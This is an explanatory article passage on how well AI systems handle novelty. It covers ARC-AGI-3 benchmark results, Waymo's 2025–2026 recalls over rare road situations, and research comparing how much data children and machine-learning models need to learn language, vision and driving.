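The private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to prepare for because they differ from the public ones. But companies can still train their models to explore small grid games and work out the rules. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. It scored far higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When a Witness game used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules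 before making a move. On a game with a more unusual mix of rules, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. They are still a good reason not to treat Opus 5's 30.2% as a pure measure of adaptability. Whether the same doubt applies to Astra depends on how it does on different kinds of games, preferably ones designed after its release.

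There is also evidence of a broader improvement. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers see the same abilities behind mathematical results from 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Practice on small grid games wouldn't be enough to produce such results. The human players also had relevant experience, since many adults have played video games and all of them have spent years working out unfamiliar gadgets.

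Other competition entries do depend heavily on preparation. Tufa Labs, which won the preview competition, also won the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes its winning entry at an earlier stage as a small open language model that played by writing and running code. Because competitors build their systems for these games, their scores are weaker evidence of how a general-purpose model would cope with something new.

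### What the action count leaves out

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that efficiency could be measured by data, time, computing or risk, but counts actions because this allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Counting actions favours a player that can do a lot of thinking for each move. It also ignores everything the player learned before the first move, which for a language model includes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

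Astra was more expensive than people, however. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If people finish the private games as often as the public ones, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. Preserving Astra's reasoning made it cheaper to run. The best run under the standard harness cost $26,098, and on the games Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens when it could keep its reasoning.

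The foundation doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The detector in the traffic circle had a harder problem in this respect, because the Marines could invent a new trick once they saw how it behaved. It also couldn't experiment, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can make a wrong move, see what happens and try something else.

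Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch the next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. The test will still emphasize novelty, but its tasks will require systems to come up with new ideas of their own as well as discover rules that someone else made.

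## Why do driverless cars still need rare situations added one by one?

A driverless car has to cope with whatever happens on a public road, and unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, it may not get a second try. Alphabet's Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 it issued recalls over how its cars handled stopped school buses, flooded roads, police hand signals and, twice, closed freeway lanes.

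### Counting the situations a fleet has missed

Driving has the same long tail of rare cases that made it hard to collect enough recordings for the Marines' detector. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and each arises once per billion miles, so a fleet meets one of them about every million miles. After *m* million miles, the chance that the fleet has never met a particular kind is about e^(−m/1,000).

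According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. At that rate, the total would reach about 250 million by December 2026, and the fleet would have met about 221 of the 1,000 kinds of rare situation. Waymo has added many cars since 2025, so the real total is probably higher, but even 400 million miles would leave 670 kinds unmet.

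The fleet drives two million miles a week and meets an unusual situation about twice a week. More than three-quarters of these situations are of a kind that none of its cars has met before. To meet 95% of the kinds, the fleet would have to drive three billion miles in total, which would take another 26 years at that pace.

People can't be relying on practice with each kind of rare situation either. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and will probably meet none of the 1,000 kinds. A teenager who passes a driving test after a few dozen hours at the wheel has had even less chance of meeting one.

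The arithmetic changes if experience with one kind helps with others. Say the 1,000 kinds fall into 20 families of 50, and meeting any member of a family prepares a driver for the rest. Each family then turns up 50 times per billion miles, and the chance of missing any given family in 250 million miles is about four in a million. So the length of the tail depends on the learner as well as the road. A row of cones and a line of police cars belong to the same family for a driver who understands "this road is closed" as one idea, but they are two rare situations for software that handles each separately.

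### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

Narrow assumptions can come from engineers as well as from training data. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major U.S. transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was doing.

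Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognise that she was moving steadily into the car's lane. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

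Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed. This is a broader repair than adding a rule for pedestrians outside crosswalks, which would have covered one missing case. The change should help with anything the system has trouble naming, perhaps including a person partly hidden by a cardboard box.

### What Waymo recalled

In a software recall, the company files a report with NHTSA describing a safety defect and usually updates the cars over the air, so they rarely go to a workshop. Waymo's recalls before December 2025 already covered a range of unusual cases. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* describes one recall because cars misjudged vehicles under tow, another after a car hit a utility pole, and a third after 16 low-speed collisions with objects such as gates and chains.

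| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| April 2026 | Flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | New software |

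Driving software combines trained neural networks with rules that engineers wrote, and it is seldom clear from the filings which part was at fault, so these may not all be failures of a network on unfamiliar input. In at least two of the recalls, the car had detected the relevant object or condition.

For example, American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars were stopping and then setting off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting behind a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move.

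Stopped school buses are common. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars met thousands of them a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). More recordings of buses might not have prevented the mistake, because a change elsewhere in the software had upset the balance between two sensible but conflicting aims.

The flood recall also involved a decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Ferrell's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026) reports that the water swept it into a creek. Sixteen days earlier, another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the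 same city, according to Traffic Technology Today.

This car detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so a better flood detector might have made no difference. The DARPA detector, by contrast, apparently failed to recognize the Marines as people.

### The officer behind the traffic

The recall over police hand signals is the closest to the problem of the hidden person. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account of the filing (26E087000). It says that on 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

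Neither the officer nor the approaching vehicle was in sight when the car set off. The officer's order still applied, and the officer may well have been able to see the vehicle from the middle of the road. People obey traffic officers partly because an officer's signal can carry information about things a driver can't see.

AutoSpies says the car "apparently forgot" the order once it lost sight of the officer. That would resemble the failures in the tests of object permanence, but the facts also fit other explanations. The software may have stopped tracking the officer. Or it may have kept a good estimate of where the officer was, but obeyed a stop signal only while it could see someone giving it. Engineers might have chosen such a rule so that a car wouldn't wait forever for an officer who had left. Each explanation would require a different repair, and only some involve anything the system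 learned from examples.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo started sending out new software in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic.

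A child playing red light, green light would probably stay still if somebody walked between her and the caller. But she might creep forward if she thought the caller couldn't see her.

### How engineers add a missing case

The quickest remedy is to keep the cars away from the danger. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where faster roads were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. A restriction like this can protect every car within hours, but only if someone knows where the danger will be, so a car could still drive into water from a burst main on a dry day.

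Engineers can also change the rules or priorities. After the school-bus fix, the software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for flashing red lights. This kind of change is precise and fairly easy to check, but every new priority can conflict with the old ones. The school-bus defect arose from such a conflict, and thirty special rules make 435 pairs that could conflict.

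If a trained network fails to recognise something, engineers can search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, label them and retrain the network. This works best for situations that are uncommon but not extremely rare. A fleet that has driven 250 million miles will probably have no recordings of an event that occurs once per billion miles.

Simulation can fill some of that gap. The most recent method uses a learned world model, a network trained to predict what a scene will look like next, given what has happened so far and what the car does. Engineers start with a real drive or a written description and add something unusual. The driving software chooses an action, the model generates what the car's sensors would then pick up, and the cycle repeats. In February 2026, Waymo introduced such a model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and laser-scanner data and can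 generate scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

For the May crash, engineers could generate thousands of versions in which a bus, a van or a cyclist hides the officer for one second or for ten. But the simulator has to keep track of the officer while something blocks the view, and programs that generate video have had trouble tracking hidden objects. If the simulated officer sometimes disappeared for good behind the van, the car would learn that it was fine to drive on. A person or a search program also has to come up with the scene before the simulator can produce variations of it.

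A remote human can help with cases nobody has prepared for, but not reliably. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and contacted a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has been investigating this and other incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

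### One situation or a whole class?

The freeway recalls are the best test of how far a fix extends, because Waymo tried to solve the same problem several times in one year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the early incidents, in which six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operating changes to help the cars better recognise and respond to closures.

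On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. According to the filing, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways again. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

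That looks like an attempt to fix a whole class of situations. Slowing down when the car *might* be in a construction zone is particularly general, since it doesn't depend on identifying every sign and cone correctly.

But the problem came back. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) cites the November filing (26E086000) and counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), and Waymo stopped its freeway service in other states too. By late November, Waymo's only remedy was still to stay off freeways.

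On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo trying to get round them until an officer steered into its path. This kind of closure has no cones or ramp signs, and no map could have shown it in advance, but most drivers would understand that they shouldn't pass.

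The pattern resembles the noise experiments, in which networks trained on several kinds of damaged picture still failed on another. But it doesn't prove that the June fix covered only the cases that prompted it, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly that autumn. Eleven failures in those six weeks would be terrible if the cars met 20 closures, but would mean the fix worked nearly every time if they met 20,000. Even so, California's regulator judged the remaining failures too dangerous, and Waymo agreed that its cars needed another remedy.

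On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). The original filing linked 12 citations to the conflict over obstructing buses. The incident with the remote assistant had a different immediate cause, so the fix may have resolved the conflict but not other causes of cars passing buses.

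Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software also tend to have the same blind spot, which is why five of them could drive into closed zones in Phoenix on one day. During a large power cut in San Francisco in 2025, Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections. Dozens of cars confused in the same way can block a district, a much bigger problem than one confused human driver. But when Waymo finds a good fix, every car has it within a couple of weeks, including cars that have never met the problem.

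### Are people any better?

On average, human drivers are much worse than driverless cars. Waymo's cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, according to company data reported in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its analysis of federal data showed that crashes per million miles fell.

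Driverless cars can have far fewer crashes than people and still be poor at handling odd situations. As an invented example, suppose people have 100 serious crashes over a given distance, 95 in ordinary conditions and five in unusual ones. A fleet that avoided every ordinary crash, and was exactly as bad as people in unusual conditions, would have 95% fewer crashes. If it were twice as bad as people in unusual conditions, it would still have 90% fewer. Human drivers cause many crashes because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and a machine can avoid those without being good at handling unfamiliar situations.

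Waymo also takes its cars out of some of the conditions they handle worst, which human drivers often don't do. This is a good way to prevent injuries, but it means the crash rate measures how safely Waymo runs its service more than how well its cars adapt.

According to Scripps News, a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly did things like drive into active crime scenes or ignore emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. Both claims could easily be true of a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

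People also mishandle these situations. More than half of flood drownings in the United States happen after someone drives into dangerous water, and roughly 900 people a year die in crashes in American road-construction zones. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* points out that a suddenly blocked ramp confuses human drivers too. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles also passed the stopped school bus. But people who pass a school bus often do so because they saw the signals and decided not to wait, or weren't paying attention, rather than because they failed to understand something new.

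The hardest case to judge is a collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She ran into the road near her school from between queued cars, hidden by a tall SUV. The Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo told reporters that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). A car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

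The model compares reactions after the child came into view, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going at 17 mph. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers how the car is meant to behave around schools at such times. Many parents don't slow down in these conditions, but one driving past that SUV might have done so because a child *could* be behind it. That takes no more knowledge of likely hiding places than the seeker has in hide-and-seek.

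### Robots in other people's homes

Household robots face a milder version of the problem, since every kitchen is different but most contain much the same things. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom in homes that were not in the training data. The model did better as its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Data from other kinds of robot and from the web also helped.

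So robots don't need every new kitchen added one by one, as long as they have trained in enough different ones. But the chores stayed the same from home to home, and the robot still made mistakes, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles. A new kitchen differs from the old ones in many small ways that training can cover. A pan on fire is a different kind of novelty, and success at putting away dishes is little evidence of how the robot would respond to a fire.

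## How much experience do children and machines each start from?

A teenager who passes a driving test after a few dozen hours at the wheel has already spent about 17 years looking at roads, crossing them and riding in the back seat. If those years don't count as training, people learn to drive from almost nothing. Including them means estimating how much experience they contained, and the estimate depends greatly on the unit of measurement.

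### Words heard and tokens read

Researchers estimate how much language children hear by recording samples of family life and scaling up. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues found in 2017 that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a figure of about 50 million words by age five, which implies a yearly rate perhaps two or three times higher. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour.

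Samuel Knoche lists the training totals of several open machine-learning models in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Learner | Approximate amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child of five | 50 million words |
| Child of 12 | Tens of millions to 100 million words |
| Young adult | 200 million words |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion tokens |
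| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion tokens |

Patel puts the figure for the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions. The open models in the table were trained on roughly 150,000 to 400,000 times the 100 million words a 12-year-old has encountered. Even if the estimate for children were ten times too low, the smallest of these ratios would still be roughly 15,000.

### What comes in through the eyes

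Language is a small part of what a child takes in. In a 2024 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the optic nerves as a large language model gets from text. Knoche redoes the calculation for a 12-year-old with more cautious figures:

- Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, a rate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas.
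- The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so together they supply only about 1.2 times as much information as one eye, or 12 million bits a second.
- Over 200 million waking seconds, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model. But neither bits nor words measure how much there was to learn. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a second ago, and this repetition also affects the estimate of 50 million images for a child of four to six. The calculation also leaves out the pictures and video that many large models train on, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a reply to the post.

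### Training on a child's share of words

Another approach is to give a machine about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe its two main text contests, which allow 100 million and 10 million words of training text. Entrants may train a model on the same text about ten times.

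The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM entry they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score nearly 90%.

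Some entries in the 2025 contest did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though they did worse on a broader set of language tasks. So a model can learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests from about as much language as a child encounters, and training on far more text adds little to that.

Less common constructions are harder. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Standard GPT-2 models trained on 10 million to 50 million words hardly beat chance on such questions, and more text didn't help. Five-year-olds, who have heard about 50 million words, process grammar much as adults do, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite.

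Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text also couldn't reliably learn from examples in their input, a skill that seems basic in larger models. They cite earlier work suggesting that the parts of a network needed for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times as much language as a 12-year-old has heard. Toddlers can attach a new word to its meaning after very few exposures, so this is some of the better evidence that the gap between children and machines isn't just a difference in how much language they receive.

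Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first contest that models can learn robust facts about language from a human-sized amount of text, but don't yet learn in a way that is plausible for people. One difference is that models see the same text repeatedly, while a child hears a conversation only once. Another is that the kind of text seems to matter little to models. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models and children process language differently. However, BLiMP wasn't limited to words children typically hear, which may hide some of the benefit of child-directed speech.

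Nearly all of this evidence is about English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new contest that adds Dutch and Chinese.

### Learning from one child's camera

A child hears "cup" while looking at a cup, a pairing that text alone can't reproduce. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on video from a camera worn by one child, paired with transcripts of what adults said to the child. The training encouraged the network to represent a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similarly, and to represent mismatched frames and words differently. The model learned to match words with objects and could recognise some new examples of those objects.

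*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that the training video lasted 61 hours, which is about five days of life for a child who is awake 12 hours a day. The model had no built-in knowledge of grammar or objects, so the result shows that a general learning method can learn some word meanings from a small amount of a child's real experience.

Later work has tested how far this depends on the particular child and training method. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data, and covered all three children in the same set of recordings. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) designed a model to favour treating a scene as separate objects. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the original model on a word-matching test. This is a modest gain for an assumption that many psychologists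 consider central to infant learning.

The original training also shuffled the video and repeated it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that differences like this prevent researchers from drawing conclusions about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses part of that criticism with a model that processes the video once, in order, and still learns to connect words with objects.

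All of these models fall far short of a toddler, but they have had far less experience. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used 138 of the 478 hours recorded by the three children. The newer BabyView collection has more than 800 hours from 31 children, an average of about 26 hours each. A model trained on these recordings also can't pick up a cup, drop it, or point at it to get somebody to say its name.

### The same few cups

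The arrangement of a child's experience may matter as well as its amount. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) examined head-camera pictures from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They counted how often each individual object appeared, across eight kinds of object that included cups, spoons and chairs.

On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's experience of its kind, and the top three for 78%. In an extreme case from an earlier diary study, a boy's experience of "ducks" consisted mainly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Yet infants of 6 to 12 months can often pick out an unfamiliar example of a common object when they hear its name.

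Infants see the same cup upright, upside down, half hidden and in the sink. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that this mixture of very similar and very different views helps infants recognise other cups. To see if the idea was plausible, they trained three networks from scratch on small sets of pictures of animal faces or computer-generated objects. They compared two versions of each set, with the same number of pictures in both. In one, a few individual animals or objects appeared in most of the pictures, from many angles. In the other, all the individuals appeared equally often.

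The networks recognised new individuals slightly better after training on the uneven sets. This advantage appeared with every network and both kinds of picture. The uneven sets had variety in the views of each object, so the result need not contradict the finding that networks generalise better from more varied examples. Whether infants benefit in the same way is unknown, because nobody has yet changed which objects they see and measured the effect.

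### A video game with the meaning removed

By adulthood, people have learned from all this experience what to expect in new situations. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much those expectations help people play a simple video game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a key and a door. Adults know without being told that the figure can climb the ladders, that the spikes are dangerous and that the key opens the door.

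The researchers made versions of the game that removed one kind of clue at a time. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side. Several of these changes slowed players substantially. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked.

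A program that learned by exploring played a smaller, related game. Hiding what objects meant or which surfaces were usable hardly affected it, because it had started with no information about what things like ladders were for. But it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

Much of a person's speed at a new game therefore comes from knowledge that the program doesn't have. Comparing the two on the original version measures both this knowledge and the ability to learn. Even in the hardest version, people still knew how to move around a space and expected objects to persist. The experiment doesn't show where that knowledge came from, or whether a program with the same knowledge would learn as fast as a person.

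### Who thinks the gap is real?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a 2025 interview that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* reports his main argument that people learn more reliably than models, and from less data, even in mathematics and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared them. Sutskever compared the models of the time to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at that but little else. The interview took place before the 2026 models mastered ARC-AGI-3.

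Patel agrees that the gap is real and argues that evolution, sensory experience and brain size can't explain it. He says AI companies still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and that a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would try it once or twice.

Knoche thinks most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fair. Knoche attributes what remains largely to the brain's greater size and its use of imagined practice, and thinks engineers could close much of it with more computing and methods they already roughly understand. Byrnes believes the brain uses much better learning algorithms that nobody has yet discovered, and guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI.

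### Can evolution supply the missing training?

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to count as a person's pretraining, even though evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but it can hold only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its about 3 billion pairs of letters has four possible values and so takes two bits. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

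This is a strong argument against children inheriting anything like a trained network's weights, but a weaker one against inherited priors, because a short program can give a network a useful start. Knoche describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on moving patterns generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. The patterns contained no words, and the rules that produced them would take up far less space than the model's weights.

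A speed-up of 1.6 is tiny compared with a gap of 150,000, but the experiment used only one crude set of patterns, while evolution has tested many variations. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, so the disagreement about inherited priors is narrower than it first appears.

### What blind and deaf people show

People's intelligence doesn't seem to come from the quantity of sensory data they receive. Byrnes estimates, without having checked the figure carefully, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight, and he says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, makes a similar point about reasoning ability, but says that deaf and blind people do much worse on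 language tasks.

This seriously weakens the 15-to-1 comparison of bits as an explanation for the gap, because a child who loses nearly all of those bits doesn't lose a comparable share of intelligence. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than his 200 million words.

But the argument doesn't show that sensory experience is unimportant. A blind child can learn from touch and hearing that a box is hollow and that a ball inside it stays there. Sight, touch and hearing overlap so much that a child without one of them may receive far fewer bits but miss few basic facts about the world. A text-only model has none of the three. Blind people can also act, just as sighted people can, so the evidence from them doesn't count against the value of being able to act.

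Gwern's essay also discusses whether children need fewer examples because they can choose what to explore and whom to ask. In theory, a learner that picks its examples well could need exponentially fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains the gap, because what children actually choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

### The teenager at the wheel

Patel says that even if you count a teenager's first 16 years, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough check supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At an average of 25 mph, the roughly 200 million miles that Knoche gives for Waymo would take 8 million hours, or about 90 times as long. At the same speed, the 10 billion miles that Tesla customers have driven with the company's supervised system would take about 4,400 times as long.

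These figures are for miles driven, which may not be the miles the software learned from, and Waymo's figure leaves out billions of simulated miles. Neither company has tried to find out how little data would be enough.

Knoche suspects that the car's computer causes much of the problem. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes half a byte. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain would be more than 4,000 times as large. A small network may need far more examples to become as skilled as a large one.

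Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole training set. But he argues that no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years playing in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then practise for 30 hours in a real car and drive as well as a person. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

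Knoche replies that such a system might be too big for a car, and gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times as much practice as 30 hours, but much less than a teenager's whole life. The estimate supports the claim that total experience needn't be vast, but doesn't resolve Byrnes's point about the final 30 hours. Nobody has built either system, but that is only moderate evidence that the algorithms are inadequate, because cost and the limits of virtual worlds might also explain it.

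### Would a much bigger model need less data?

Bigger language models do learn more from each token. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models of different sizes, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted their results with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss on text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

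Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed cost, the loss is lowest where moving a little spending from data to parameters makes no difference, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, so together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then grow to take its place without raising the loss, which means the model needs only a smaller amount of data, D′:

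B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Knoche roughly estimates that the brain has 15 times as many parameters as one of the largest current models. A model that much larger would need about a quarter as much data. *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a LessWrong discussion of the same question, points out that a tenfold saving is small compared with a gap of 1,000 to a million times.

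Size would still not explain the gap if the constants were slightly different. The saving grows as β shrinks, but it never exceeds e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34. For size to explain a 150,000-fold gap, α would have to be below about 0.084, a quarter of the fitted value.

The shape of the formula is much less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on billions of tokens, and nobody has trained a 100-trillion-parameter model on 100 million words to see if it still holds. The formula treats the two penalties as independent, so it assumes that a very large network doesn't use scarce data differently. It also covers models trained on most of their text only once, while Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times can be almost as good as having four times as much of it.

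Loss on web text is also an imperfect measure of skill. A person could have a high loss because they can't guess the next word of a tax form. The calculation is good evidence that simply enlarging today's language models won't make them learn from as little text as people do, but weak evidence about how a brain's size affects its learning, since brains may learn by different rules.

### Practising in the head

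Knoche's other main explanation is model-based learning, in which a learner builds an internal model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to simulate possible actions. EfficientZero V2, the program that would be scaled up in the driving estimate, learns Atari games this way. After about two hours of play on each game, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to search for a long time, it scored 100 points compared with about 70,000 for a person, presumably because people have a better idea of where to look.

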